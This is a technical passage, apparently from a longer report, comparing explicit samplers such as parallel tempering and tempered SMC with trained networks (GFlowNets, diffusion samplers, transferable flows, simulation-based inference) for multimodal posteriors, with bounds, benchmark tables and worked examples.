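With alternating swaps, adding chains reduces latency on parallel hardware but increases total arithmetic. The round-trip rate rises toward a limit of 1/(2 + 2Λ) per scan, or 100 round trips per 1,000 scans here. For large Λ, total arithmetic is lowest with about 2Λ levels, at about 8Λ² chain updates per round trip. Under simplifying assumptions, Syed and colleagues find that Λ grows like √d and depends little on the number of modes, so the number of chain updates per round trip would grow only in proportion to d.

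That estimate assumes that each chain's V becomes independent of its previous value between swaps, which is not exactly true in practice. The assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a chain can refresh V while staying in one peak. Syed and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation on several multimodal problems, but they expect it to be crude for very complex ones, such as inferring DNA copy numbers in high dimensions.

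When neighbouring distributions barely overlap, neural networks can help with the swaps. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) uses networks to move each state toward the high-probability region of the neighbouring chain's distribution before proposing the swap. As with other learned proposals, the acceptance test corrects for the networks' errors, and the outer loop remains ordinary code.

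### Tempered SMC on the same two peaks

Tempered SMC uses the same flattened distributions one after another. Suppose a = 6, with 1,000 particles and ten stages from β = 0.1 to β = 1. At β = 0.1 the particles cross easily, so a short run divides them almost evenly between the peaks. The program then weights each particle by L(x)^0.1, resamples, and runs a few MCMC steps at β = 0.2. By β = 0.5 almost no particle crosses in a short run, but crossing is no longer necessary because each peak already has its share.

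The method also works when the peaks have different heights. Suppose two peaks have the same shape but hold 80% and 20% of the posterior. At β = 0.1, the larger peak holds only about 53%. At each later stage, a typical particle in the larger peak gets about 4^0.1 ≈ 1.15 times the weight of one in the smaller peak. After nine of these stages, the larger peak's share reaches 80% without any particle crossing between peaks.

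Resampling adds random error to the share of particles at each peak. For two equal peaks, 1,000 independent draws give each share a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the initial draw and nine resamplings each add that much noise, the error is about 5 points. A sampler with more stages therefore needs more particles to keep the error from growing.

Zhang and colleagues point out that SMC and parallel tempering do similar work but parallelize different parts of it. SMC runs its particles in parallel and steps through its temperatures in sequence, while parallel tempering runs its temperatures in parallel and produces its samples in sequence.

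### When tempering is fast

*Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) divides the space into regions with one peak each and gives conditions for fast mixing. Each chain must mix quickly inside every region, and the most flattened chain must move easily between regions. Neighbouring distributions must also overlap enough for swaps to succeed. If the peaks are not symmetric, each region's probability must also not become too small as the target is flattened.

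These conditions hold for equally weighted Gaussians of the same shape, and Woodard and colleagues also proved fast mixing for a Gaussian mixture with unequal weights. Ge, Lee and Risteski (2018) extended the guarantees to mixtures of shifted copies of one well-behaved distribution. They used simulated tempering, in which a single chain moves up and down the temperature ladder, and their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the dimension.

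Polynomial bounds can still be very loose. Woodard and colleagues' bound has a factor of 2^12·(N + 1)^4·J³ in its denominator, where J is the number of regions. With two regions, N = 10, an overlap of one half and perfect mixing everywhere else, it guarantees convergence on a scale of about two billion steps, while the plain chain at a = 6 crosses in about 66 million. With those settings, the guarantee beats the plain chain's crossing time only when a exceeds about 6.5, although actual tempering runs may be much faster than the guarantee.

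*Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators* (Marion and Mathews, 2018) proves finite-particle error bounds for SMC that are within a logarithmic factor of comparable MCMC bounds. *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (Mathews, 2022) gives bounds that require fast mixing only inside each peak, which establishes an advantage over MCMC when MCMC moves slowly between peaks.

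Recent results need less knowledge of where the peaks are. *Polynomial complexity sampling from multimodal distributions using sequential Monte Carlo* (Han, Iyer and Slepčev, 2025) studies energies with two wells and assumes that each well keeps a non-negligible share of the probability at every temperature used. The time needed to simulate Langevin dynamics directly grows exponentially in the inverse temperature, 1/ε. According to the abstract, the cost of tempered SMC grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/ε, though multiplying the parameters in the paper's simplified theorem gives the fifth power. *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (Son, 2026) proves a similar result for parallel tempering, with a bound that grows as the eleventh power of 1/ε.

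If 1/ε is the number of readings, doubling the data squares the plain sampler's crossing time, from 66 million to about 4 × 10^15. The same doubling multiplies the fifth-power bound by 32 and Son's by 2,048. But the constants in both theorems depend on the dimension and the landscape, and Han and colleagues say theirs are not explicit. The results therefore show that large amounts of data need not make separated peaks intractable, but not that the amount of computation is manageable in high dimensions.

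### How flattening can hide a peak

Tempering can fail badly when the peaks have different widths. Suppose the posterior gives half its probability to a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and half to one with variance σ. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2025), in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts*, give the ratio of the broad peak's probability to the narrow one's at inverse temperature β as

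σ^(d(1−β)/2).

With σ = 4, d = 20 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 4^9, or about 262,000. An SMC run with 1,000 particles would almost certainly start with none in the narrow peak, so later stages would have no particles there to copy. In parallel tempering, states would almost never move between the narrow peak and the flattened chains in either direction. Extra temperatures do not help because the narrow peak's share of the probability is still tiny at the flattened end.

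In a posterior over theories, a theory occupies a narrow peak if the data determine its parameters tightly, while a vaguer theory with many workable settings occupies a broad one. Tempering can lose the precise theory even when both have the same posterior probability. Tempering can also fail on other targets. Woodard and colleagues cite a proof by Bhatnagar and Randall that parallel and simulated tempering mix exponentially slowly on a standard model of magnetism with three states per site, whatever temperatures the user chooses.

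An alternative to flattening the target is to blur it with noise. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Young, Cordero-Encinar et al., 2026) uses the distributions of √λ·X + √(1−λ)·Z, where X is a draw from the target, Z is Gaussian noise and λ rises to 1. Each peak keeps its correct share of the probability throughout, because adding noise to a draw does not change which peak it came from.

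To follow this path, however, the sampler needs the gradient of the blurred log density, which is an average over all the clean points that could have produced a given noisy point. When the noise is large, almost any clean point could have produced it, so the average covers nearly the whole original target. Young and colleagues estimate this gradient with an inner SMC sampler, which may have to deal with the separated peaks again.

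### Why the target's values may not be enough

Some posteriors are impractical to sample accurately with any method that relies only on target evaluations. In the earlier example, thirty yes-or-no statements give about a billion possible theories. If one theory has half the posterior probability and the rest share the other half equally, all the others evaluate to the same value, so evaluating them gives no clue to where the high-probability theory is. A program that makes a million evaluations has about one chance in 1,000 of finding it. If the program fails, its results give no basis for weighting that theory more than any other, and its answer has a total variation error of about one half.

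He and Zhang's lower bound extends this reasoning to smooth targets. They start from a target with a flat plateau and mark out many balls on it that do not overlap. For each ball, they construct a new target by smoothly raising the density there until the ball gains about ε of probability. Until an algorithm evaluates a point inside the right ball, it gets the same values and gradients as it would from the original target, so it has to search nearly all of them. The number of evaluations is of order

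(LM/(dε))^Θ(d),

where L bounds the curvature, M is the average squared distance from the origin and ε is the allowed error. With LM/d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the base is 1,000. He and Zhang's construction gives an exponent of about d/2, so ten dimensions already require around 10^15 evaluations, leaving out an unknown constant factor in the base. They also describe an algorithm with a matching upper bound, up to the constant in the exponent.

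Looking only for the best explanation would not help. For some ranges of L, M and d, He and Zhang show that finding the lowest energy takes vastly more evaluations than sampling does. A sampler can miss a very deep but tiny well if it contains almost no probability, but an optimizer has to find it.

The lower bound counts only evaluations, not other computation, so it also applies to training. Suppose a GFlowNet learns about one such target only from its scores, and no evaluation during training lands in the raised ball. Many other possible targets would give the same scores, so no weight update computed from them can reveal the ball's location. In the worst case, training needs as many evaluations as a sampler would. The network may be able to reuse what it learned on later queries, but if a new query has an unrelated hidden peak, the network has no information about that peak's location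 without further evaluations.

The exponential growth comes from the dimension d, the number of unknowns. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) combines reverse diffusion, which gradually removes noise, with importance sampling. The number of queries this method needs is polynomial in every parameter except d, so even widely separated peaks can be manageable when there are only a few unknowns.

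### What extra information gets around the bound

A method can escape the lower bound if it uses information beyond the values and gradients it has queried. This could be a formula showing that the target is a mixture of known components, or a pattern learned from related problems. Exact samples from the target are even more useful. For a mixture of m well-behaved components, Lee and Santana-Gijzen report that roughly m/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The sampler picks one of these samples at random and runs an ordinary chain from there. The samples already cover the peaks in about the right proportions, so the chain only has to mix locally.

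The greenhouse training program simulates each case by drawing a cause and then generating a log from it. The cause is therefore an exact sample from the posterior for that log, obtained without a search. A network trained on these pairs can learn about peaks that would be hard to find by evaluating scores, provided similar logs appear often enough in the simulations.

Users often have no exact samples but know a point near each peak, perhaps from running an optimizer many times. Jumping directly between these points can still fail in high dimensions. If a program tries to shift a state from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction to one with variance 4, a typical acceptance probability is about exp(−0.318d) in d dimensions. For d = 100, this is about one in 65 trillion, the same as in the importance-sampling example.

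Lee and Santana-Gijzen avoid this by making the target sharper instead of flatter, multiplying it by narrow bumps centred on the known points. At the sharpest level every peak looks much like its bump, so jumps between peaks succeed. The sampler then gradually removes the bumps until it is sampling the original target. It estimates the peaks' relative weights at each level and corrects for them so that no peak loses its share. The running time is polynomial in the number of peaks, the number of levels and a measure of how slowly a chain mixes within each peak, among other quantities. With Gaussian bumps, the schedule they analyse has on the order of d² levels.

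Lee and Santana-Gijzen do not recommend the current algorithm for practical use, partly because it draws fresh samples to estimate the weights at every level. The theorem also requires each starting point to pick out enough of its own peak's probability, which may be difficult when broad and narrow peaks are close together. Someone still has to find the peaks, and the lower bound applies to that search in the worst case. In a system like the Scientist AI, a trained generator of explanations could perhaps suggest starting points for an explicit sampler, but the theorem's guarantee would not cover any peak the generator missed.

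High dimension sometimes makes sampling easier. *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling* (Chak, 2024) considers targets in d dimensions that are strongly log-concave outside a ball of radius R. With the other parameters fixed, sampling takes only polynomially many evaluations if R is less than a small multiple of √d, because almost all the probability then lies outside the ball. The sampler can flatten the target inside the ball and correct the result with importance weights. If R exceeds a larger multiple of √d, every algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

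The two-Gaussian example does not meet Chak's condition in any dimension. If the other unknowns are ordinary Gaussians, the valley at the midpoint extends through the whole space, so no ball can contain it.

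## Does a trained network escape the problem of separated peaks?

A trained network can cover peaks that a Markov chain would need millions of steps to move between, but only if its training includes them. Simulated training cases include every peak that the prior generates often enough. A network trained only on the target's unnormalized scores has to find the peaks during training, which on most test problems has taken far more target evaluations than parallel tempering.

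### Learning from simulations and learning from scores

When the greenhouse training program simulates its cases, the faulty sensor is the true cause in 30% of them, whatever the network currently predicts. In those cases, if the network gives the sensor a probability of 0.001, the penalty is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, compared with about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the network to give the sensor a higher probability.

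A GFlowNet has no correct examples to learn from. In the simplest version of its training, the program generates an explanation x, computes its score R(x) and adjusts the network so that

Z · q(x) = R(x),

where q(x) is the network's probability of generating x and Z is a learned estimate of the total score. The penalty is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Suppose the network generates the open vent 75% of the time, the failing heater 25% of the time and the faulty sensor almost never, with Z = 0.08. The products are 0.06 and 0.02, which are the correct scores for the vent and the heater, so the penalty on both is zero. The network omits an explanation with 60% of the posterior, and its training loss gives no sign of this. If the program did evaluate the sensor while q was 0.001, the penalty would be about 53.

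GFlowNet training can use explanations from any source, including random guesses and human-written lists. If there were only three possible explanations, a few random guesses would soon include the sensor, but with a billion, the program can try only a small fraction of them.

Some training objectives also make a network abandon peaks it already covers, a failure called mode collapse. One common objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over the network's own samples, where q is the network's distribution and p is the target. If the target has two equal, distant peaks and the network covers only one, this divergence is just ln 2, about 0.69. Shifting a little probability toward the other peak puts that probability in the valley between them and increases the divergence. Training on samples from the target instead minimizes the average of ln(p/q) over those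 samples, which is infinite if the network gives one peak no probability.

Simulation has its own limit, because it draws explanations from the prior and so rarely produces improbable ones. Under a prior that halves for every extra bit, a theory that takes 30 bits to write down has a prior probability of about one in a billion. Real data could still raise its posterior probability to one half. A training run of a million simulations would almost certainly not include it, so the network could give it the right posterior probability only by generalizing from other theories.

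### Which case does a posterior over theories fall under?

The Scientist AI design uses both kinds of training. Its world model learns to generate theories, using each theory's prior times its likelihood as the training signal. Its inference machine can then learn from cases simulated under those theories. If the world model misses a theory, the simulations leave it out too, and the inference machine's training can't reveal the omission.

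The Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that the world model may miss modes. They compare training it to searching for all the world's mountains blind, with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain already visited can suggest where to look next, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding every mountain. They expect slight errors in the details of a mode the model has found to be easier to handle, because existing methods can estimate a network's errors and put intervals around its answers.

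As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system all existing scientific theories to score as candidates, although it could still miss better ones that nobody has thought of. They also suggest that language models may be good at proposing hypotheses, since people often write about causes and explanations. Both ideas would also help an explicit sampler.

### Most networks needed the target's gradient

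He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *No Trick, No Treat*, tested networks trained from scores on a mixture of 40 Gaussians. Their samplers start from random noise and move each point in many small, partly random steps, with a network helping to choose the direction. In the Denoising Diffusion Sampler (DDS), that direction comes from

network₁(x, t) + network₂(t) × ∇log p(x),

where t is the time step and the last factor is the gradient of the log target. At the start of training, the first network's output is close to 0 and the second's is 1, so the sampler behaves much like Langevin dynamics, the gradient-guided random walk behind MALA.

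He and colleagues then removed the gradient term and used a larger network in its place. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the network's samples and the target that is zero when the two distributions match:

| Training objective | With the gradient | Without the gradient | With the target's log density as an input instead | Without the gradient, after a good start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
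| Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.074 | 1.497 | 4.260 | 0.333 |
| Log-variance | 0.064 | 1.938 | 1.995 | 0.014 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.054 | 4.413 | 4.550 | 0.015 |

Trajectory balance extends the GFlowNet rule above to whole sequences of steps. The log-variance loss penalizes variation across sequences in the log ratio between the probability the sampler gives a sequence and the probability it should give.

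The samplers without the gradient covered all 40 peaks before training began, then lost them during training. For the last column, He and colleagues first trained a network without the gradient term to copy a fully trained sampler that had one, which gave an error of 0.121. Further training with log-variance or trajectory balance improved the copy, while the reverse divergence made it worse. A network may therefore not need the gradient late in training if an earlier stage has used it.

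One objective was much less sensitive to the gradient term. It penalizes violations of the equation for how probability should flow from the starting distribution to the target. In its best setting, the error was 0.0034 with the gradient term in the training runs and 0.0040 without it. But that setting used a path built from the means and variances of the 40 known Gaussians, which would not be known for a new posterior. On an ordinary path between a broad Gaussian and the target, the errors were 0.34 and 0.17, and with a narrow starting Gaussian they were about 7.

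He et al. point out that a training run that follows the gradient resembles several steps of MCMC. This blurs the line between a network trained "without data" and one trained on a sampler's output. The reliance on gradients also makes the results harder to apply to theories written as programs or sentences, which have no gradient. The experiments tested samplers for continuous unknowns, so they don't show that a GFlowNet over discrete theories would collapse, but it couldn't use the gradient that most of the successful samplers relied on.

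### How many evaluations did training take?

Training with the gradient partly amounts to running MCMC, so He and colleagues asked whether it would be more efficient to run MCMC explicitly and fit a network afterward. They generated samples with parallel tempering and trained a diffusion model on them. Almost all the other networks needed several orders of magnitude more target evaluations than this approach.

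*Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed counts. Its targets include Many-Well, a 32-dimensional distribution with many separated modes, and a distribution over the 165 coordinates of 55 particles that repel each other strongly at short range. In the table below, the sample error is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match the target. The energy error is the total variation distance between histograms of energy, the negative log density.

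| Method | Many-Well: target evaluations | Sample error | Energy error | 55 particles: target evaluations | Sample error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tempering, then a diffusion model | 8.0 million | 5.04 | 0.13 | 165,000 | 1.82 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid of tempering and diffusion | 5.3 million | 4.99 | 0.14 | 150,000 | 1.81 | 0.79 |
| DDS | 1.1 billion | 7.60 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
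| CMCD | 1.6 billion | 7.44 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| FAB | 7.2 billion | 5.70 | 0.32 | – | – | – |
| DiKL | 8.0 billion | 6.59 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| iDEM | 18 billion | 8.30 | 0.87 | 13 billion | 1.95 | – |
| BNEM | 18 billion | 8.41 | 0.31 | 6.4 billion | 1.76 | 0.18 |

The last six methods train networks without samples from the target. FAB uses an invertible network called a normalizing flow, and the other five use ideas from diffusion models. A dash means the method diverged or did much worse than the others.

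On Many-Well, the five diffusion-based methods used about 140 to 2,250 times as many evaluations as tempering followed by a diffusion model, and their errors were larger on both measures. The energy error alone would be a poor guide to missing peaks, because a sampler could miss one of two peaks with the same shape and height without changing the energy histogram.

On the particle system, however, BNEM matched the energies much better than the tempering pipeline and had a slightly lower sample error, but it used about 39,000 times as many evaluations. Rissanen and colleagues note that this target is fairly easy for MCMC, with MALA mixing in about 4,000 steps. It is hard for networks because the energy rises steeply when particles come close together, and BNEM handles this by learning a smoothed version of the energy. The large energy error in the first row therefore probably comes mostly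 from the diffusion model fitted to the samples, not from tempering. Someone who needed only the samples could leave that model out.

The gap can also be much smaller. On the 40-Gaussian mixture in two dimensions, FAB used 6.6 million evaluations and had a sample error of 2.50. The tempering pipeline used 1.2 million and had an error of 3.01. Results varied enough between runs that the difference in error may not be meaningful.

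The hybrid in the second row is Rissanen and colleagues' own method. It runs tempering only at the two highest temperatures and trains a diffusion model at each. It then extrapolates to a lower temperature T from the two models' gradients, s₁ at temperature T₁ and s₂ at the higher temperature T₂:

(1 + w)·s₁ − w·s₂, with w = (T₁ − T)/(T₂ − T₁).

With models at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0 and a target temperature of 1.0, w is 1, so the method doubles the gradient at 1.5 and subtracts the gradient at 2.0. This extrapolation is approximate, so the method corrects it with importance weights and a short run of tempering before training the next model. On Many-Well, leaving out the extrapolation raised the sample error from 4.99 to 24.59.

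These counts leave out the computation of training the networks. The hybrid used fewer target evaluations than the tempering pipeline, but Rissanen and colleagues found it slower than parallel tempering in elapsed time because it trains a model at every temperature. It also works through the temperatures in sequence, unlike parallel tempering. They expect the hybrid to compare better when each target evaluation takes a lot of computation. This could apply to theories whose likelihoods come from large neural networks, although the network generating those theories would probably be large too.

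### The same networks with and without an acceptance test

Zhang and colleagues tested the networks they had trained to assist parallel tempering by running them alone on a system of four particles. The networks mapped samples from the starting distribution to the target with no acceptance test. The samples became much worse, especially when the networks took few steps. Even the better of the two kinds of network, a diffusion model, gave two modes the wrong shares of the probability. Every version recovered the correct shares when tempering and the acceptance test were restored.

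The networks helped tempering most when it had few chains. On a 40-Gaussian mixture in ten dimensions, ordinary tempering with six chains made 17 round trips in 100,000 iterations, while the best network-assisted version made 1,743, about a 34-fold improvement per target evaluation. With 30 chains, ordinary tempering made 1,888 round trips, and the largest improvement per target evaluation was 1.7-fold. Counting only target evaluations leaves out the computation needed to run the networks, so some of the smaller gains might disappear if that computation were included.

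Parallel tempering isn't always the best explicit sampler to compare against. The diffusion-path sampler of Young and colleagues follows the same kind of path as a diffusion model but uses no trained network. On a 40-Gaussian mixture in 50 dimensions, with the same number of target evaluations, its sample error was 27 to 29, compared with 42 for parallel tempering. In two dimensions, its best version and parallel tempering were nearly equal. Part of the benefit of diffusion models may come from the path they follow rather than from learning.

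This sampler can still miss a peak. Young and colleagues started all the particles of its inner SMC sampler at the lighter of two peaks and then moved the peaks farther apart. Once the peaks were far enough apart, every sample ended up in the lighter one. They also chose some of the sampler's settings using measures of accuracy that may not be available for a new target.

### Samplers that transfer between molecules

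Amortization can be worthwhile even if it does worse in these comparisons. Unlike a Markov chain, a trained network produces independent samples with a fixed amount of compute per draw. If it works on targets outside its training data, the initial search can serve many later queries.

Researchers have tested this on peptides, short chains of amino acids that can fold into several stable shapes. The target distribution gives each shape a probability that depends on its energy. The usual explicit method is molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Rehman, Tan and colleagues note in *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) that crossing between stable shapes typically takes microseconds to seconds of simulated time, which means at least a billion steps.

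Tan, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows*, trained PROSE, a network with 285 million parameters, on simulations of 21,700 peptides. For a four-residue peptide outside the training data, a reference simulation with five billion energy evaluations visited four stable states. With one million evaluations, molecular dynamics found one of these states and PROSE found all four. Across 30 unseen peptides of this length, PROSE also covered the states better than molecular dynamics for the same GPU time, though the two matched the energy distribution about equally well.

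PROSE learned these states from explicit simulations of other molecules. The training set covers 4.3 milliseconds of simulated time, or about 4.3 trillion evaluations at the reference simulation's rate of one per femtosecond. Ordinary simulation code therefore searches for the peaks before training, and PROSE then applies what it has learned to related problems.

Its outputs also go through an explicit correction. For each proposed shape, the network can compute the probability of having generated it, so a short program can apply importance weights. The weights become less even as the peptides get longer:

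| Peptide length | ESS as a share of proposals | ESS from 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 residues | 19.1% | 1,910 |
| 4 residues | 7.1% | 710 |
| 8 residues | 1.1% | 110 |

The weights can correct the relative sizes of peaks that appear among the proposals, but they can't add a peak the network never proposes. More elaborate corrections did not clearly do better. With a million evaluations on eight-residue peptides, one version of SMC reduced the energy error from 9.4 to 7.7 but increased the error in the overall shapes from 2.0 to 2.5.

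The network's architecture can make separated peaks harder to represent. PROSE is a normalizing flow, which continuously deforms a single Gaussian into the target. To produce peaks at −6 and +6, it has to stretch that Gaussian until only a thin bridge of probability connects them. Rehman and colleagues instead generate one coordinate at a time by choosing among narrow bins, much as a language model chooses the next word. This network can give half the probability to bins near −6, half to bins near +6 and none to the bins between. Their transferable version, ROBIN, has 132 million parameters and reduces the energy error on eight-residue peptides by more than 60% compared with PROSE.

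*Langevin Flow Maps* (2026) trains a network to predict how a molecule will move. It reports that the network, started from a single shape of an unseen peptide, found a stable state that long molecular dynamics runs did not reach. Small time steps reproduced the overall distribution better, while large ones gave more accurate shares for the stable states. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (2026) continues the work on training from scores alone. For two small peptides, it trains with only energy evaluations and uses molecular dynamics data to check the results.

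Tan and colleagues caution that transfer requires the new target to belong to the same structured family as the training targets, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo methods don't need this assumption. Peptides are built from the same amino acids and obey the same physics, but theories about different parts of the world may have much less in common. Training a transferable sampler for such theories would require many related problems whose peaks another method had already found.

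## How does the error of each method fall as more compute is spent?

Once its chain has mixed, an explicit sampler gets more accurate the longer it runs, though halving its error takes four times as many steps. A trained network's error on a given query stays the same until someone trains it further, and further training may not reduce the error below some floor. For ordinary quantities, that floor is often low enough not to matter. The floor matters more for small probabilities, such as the chance of a rare harm, which also take the most compute to estimate with a sampler.

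### When a sampler becomes more accurate than a network

Suppose a program estimates a posterior mean by averaging n independent draws from a posterior with standard deviation σ. Variances of independent draws add, so the sum of the draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that, or σ/√n. For correlated or weighted draws, the ESS takes the place of n:

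typical error = σ/√ESS.

If a network's estimate of the same mean is off by a fixed amount b, the sampler is more accurate once

ESS > (σ/b)².

The sampler matches the network's error b after (σ/b)² effective draws, which is 100 draws when b = 0.1σ and 10,000 when b = 0.01σ. In the greenhouse example, the network gave a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.60 that the sensor was at fault, an error of 0.04. A variable that is 1 if the sensor is at fault and 0 otherwise has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the sampler matches the network's error after 0.24/0.04² = 150 effective draws. The Metropolis chain needs about 1.4 steps per effective draw, or about 210 steps in total.

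A network that generates samples has both a bias b and a sampling error σ/√n, where n is the number of samples. Its typical error is √(b² + σ²/n), and generating more samples shrinks only the second term. Importance weights can also remove the bias if the samples cover the target distribution. For example, PROSE's 10,000 weighted proposals for four-residue peptides had an effective sample size of 710, which corresponds to an error of about 0.04σ.

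The comparison holds only if the chain has mixed. In the example of two Gaussians at −6 and +6, the average from a chain that has not yet crossed is off by about 6, or about one posterior standard deviation (σ = √37 ≈ 6.1). A network with a bias of 0.1σ would be ten times as accurate, and the chain would have to run far past its first crossing, at around 66 million steps, to match that accuracy. An ESS computed from the stuck chain alone would still look large, because its draws within one peak are nearly independent.

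When the likelihood has a usable formula, an explicit sampler is often more efficient than amortized inference for a single data set. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, note that methods such as MCMC typically need less compute than simulation-based ones for comparable accuracy. They work on amortized inference, so they have no obvious reason to favour MCMC.

However, the extra accuracy may matter little. If someone uses the posterior mean as a best guess, the true value is typically about σ away from even the exact mean. A bias of 0.1σ raises the typical error by about half a percent, from σ to √1.01 σ.

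### What makes up a network's error

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separated two sources of error in networks trained on images. In a variational autoencoder, one network generates images from a few hidden variables, and another, the encoder, infers those variables from an image. The encoder's posterior is usually a simple Gaussian.

The approximation gap is the error that remains when an optimizer fits the best distribution of the chosen kind to each image separately. The amortization gap is the additional error from using the encoder's answer instead. Cremer and colleagues measured both in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of a photograph collection (CIFAR-10):

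| Images | Kind of posterior | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

For digits with a Gaussian, the gaps add up to 2.77 nats, so at a typical draw from the encoder, the encoder's density is about e^2.77, or 16, times the true posterior's. On the photographs, a more flexible distribution removed most of the approximation gap but none of the amortization gap. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for Gaussians from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing. These networks were small by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size for newer ones.

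*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) divides the error differently, for networks that take a whole data set as input and predict new values from it. Estimation error comes from training on a finite number M of simulated data sets, and in theory it falls in proportion to 1/M. Approximation error is the error that would remain even with the best possible weights, and only a richer architecture reduces it. Optimization error arises because training may not find the best weights, and neither a larger network nor longer training is guaranteed to reduce it.

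The 1/M rate applies to the training loss. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly as the square of the error in the answer, so the error should fall as 1/√M. The 2026 paper *Energy-based Transport for Amortized Bayesian Inference* reports a similar result from experiments that held each of several architectures fixed and varied the number of training samples N. The error fell at least as fast as 1/√N over the range tested.

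This part of a network's error therefore falls at the same rate as a sampler's, but the other parts can leave a floor. Suppose a sampler and a network both start with a statistical error of 0.1σ, and the network also has an independent floor of 0.05σ. The errors then fall as follows when the sampler takes more draws for one query and the network trains on more cases:

| Draws or training cases, relative to the start | Sampler's error | Network's error |
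|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100σ | 0.112σ |
| 4 | 0.050σ | 0.071σ |
| 16 | 0.025σ | 0.056σ |
| 100 | 0.010σ | 0.051σ |
| 10,000 | 0.001σ | 0.050σ |

Some networks can also use more compute at query time to improve accuracy. According to *GenSBI* (2026), flow-matching and diffusion networks draw a sample by solving a differential equation over several steps, so each draw takes several passes through the network. Using too few steps adds further error.

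### Inputs unlike the training data

Training controls the network's error only on data like the simulated cases. Suppose a power cut leaves a pattern in the greenhouse log that the simulator never produces. A converged sampler will still return the correct posterior over the three explanations in its model, even though none of them is right. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, point out that a network may deviate from this posterior, and its output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) notes that if the simulator is inaccurate, a network will generally miss the true posterior, however accurately it learns the simulator's.

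*It Just Takes Two* (2026) notes that a network trained on data sets of one size does not generalize to other sizes. One way to handle N independent observations is to train a network on single observations, multiply the N separate posteriors, and divide by the prior N − 1 times so that the prior counts only once. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives this rule and warns that errors can accumulate when diffusion networks apply it.

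For example, suppose the prior is nearly flat and each observation alone gives a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation 1. If the network centers each posterior 0.1 too high, combining 100 of them gives a Gaussian that is still 0.1 too high but has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The bias has grown from a tenth of a posterior standard deviation to a full standard deviation, and a sampler's estimate of the posterior mean would typically be about that far off after a single effective draw. If the network's errors were independent, they would mostly average out, and the combined error would stay at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Newer methods reduce the accumulated error, and the same review describes one that handles more than 250,000 groups of observations.

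### How reliable are these networks in practice?

In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) compared, on ten tasks with known reference posteriors, methods that learn from simulations. Each method could use between 1,000 and 100,000 simulations. They scored each method by how accurately a classifier distinguished its samples from reference samples. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the classifier was always right.

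Neural methods generally did better than classical ones that compare simulated data with the observed data directly. But on several tasks no method came close to 0.5 within the budget, including a predator–prey model with four unknowns and SLCP, a problem whose posterior has four symmetric peaks. In methods that ran MCMC on a learned likelihood, single chains often got stuck in one peak until Lueckmann and colleagues changed the sampling strategy.

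An inaccurate posterior can be too wide or too narrow, and too narrow is usually worse because it rules out plausible values. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested for overly narrow posteriors by measuring coverage, which is how often a method's regions contain the true value. A method is overconfident if, for example, its 90% regions contain the true value in only 80% of simulated cases. They tested seven problems, ranging from a model of a queue to estimating the masses of colliding black holes, with budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

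Hermans and colleagues found that every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem, including two classical methods without neural networks. Small budgets made the overconfidence worse, but a large budget did not guarantee its absence. Methods that train one network for all observations tended to be less overconfident than those that fit a new approximation to each observation. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks also reduced overconfidence, but the average could still be overconfident. They knew of no similar coverage study for MCMC but expected that one would find similar problems.

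Later work has reduced this overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) adds a term to the training objective that favours posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. The resulting networks were often either close to calibrated or underconfident. It also uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, to reduce overconfidence when there are few simulations.

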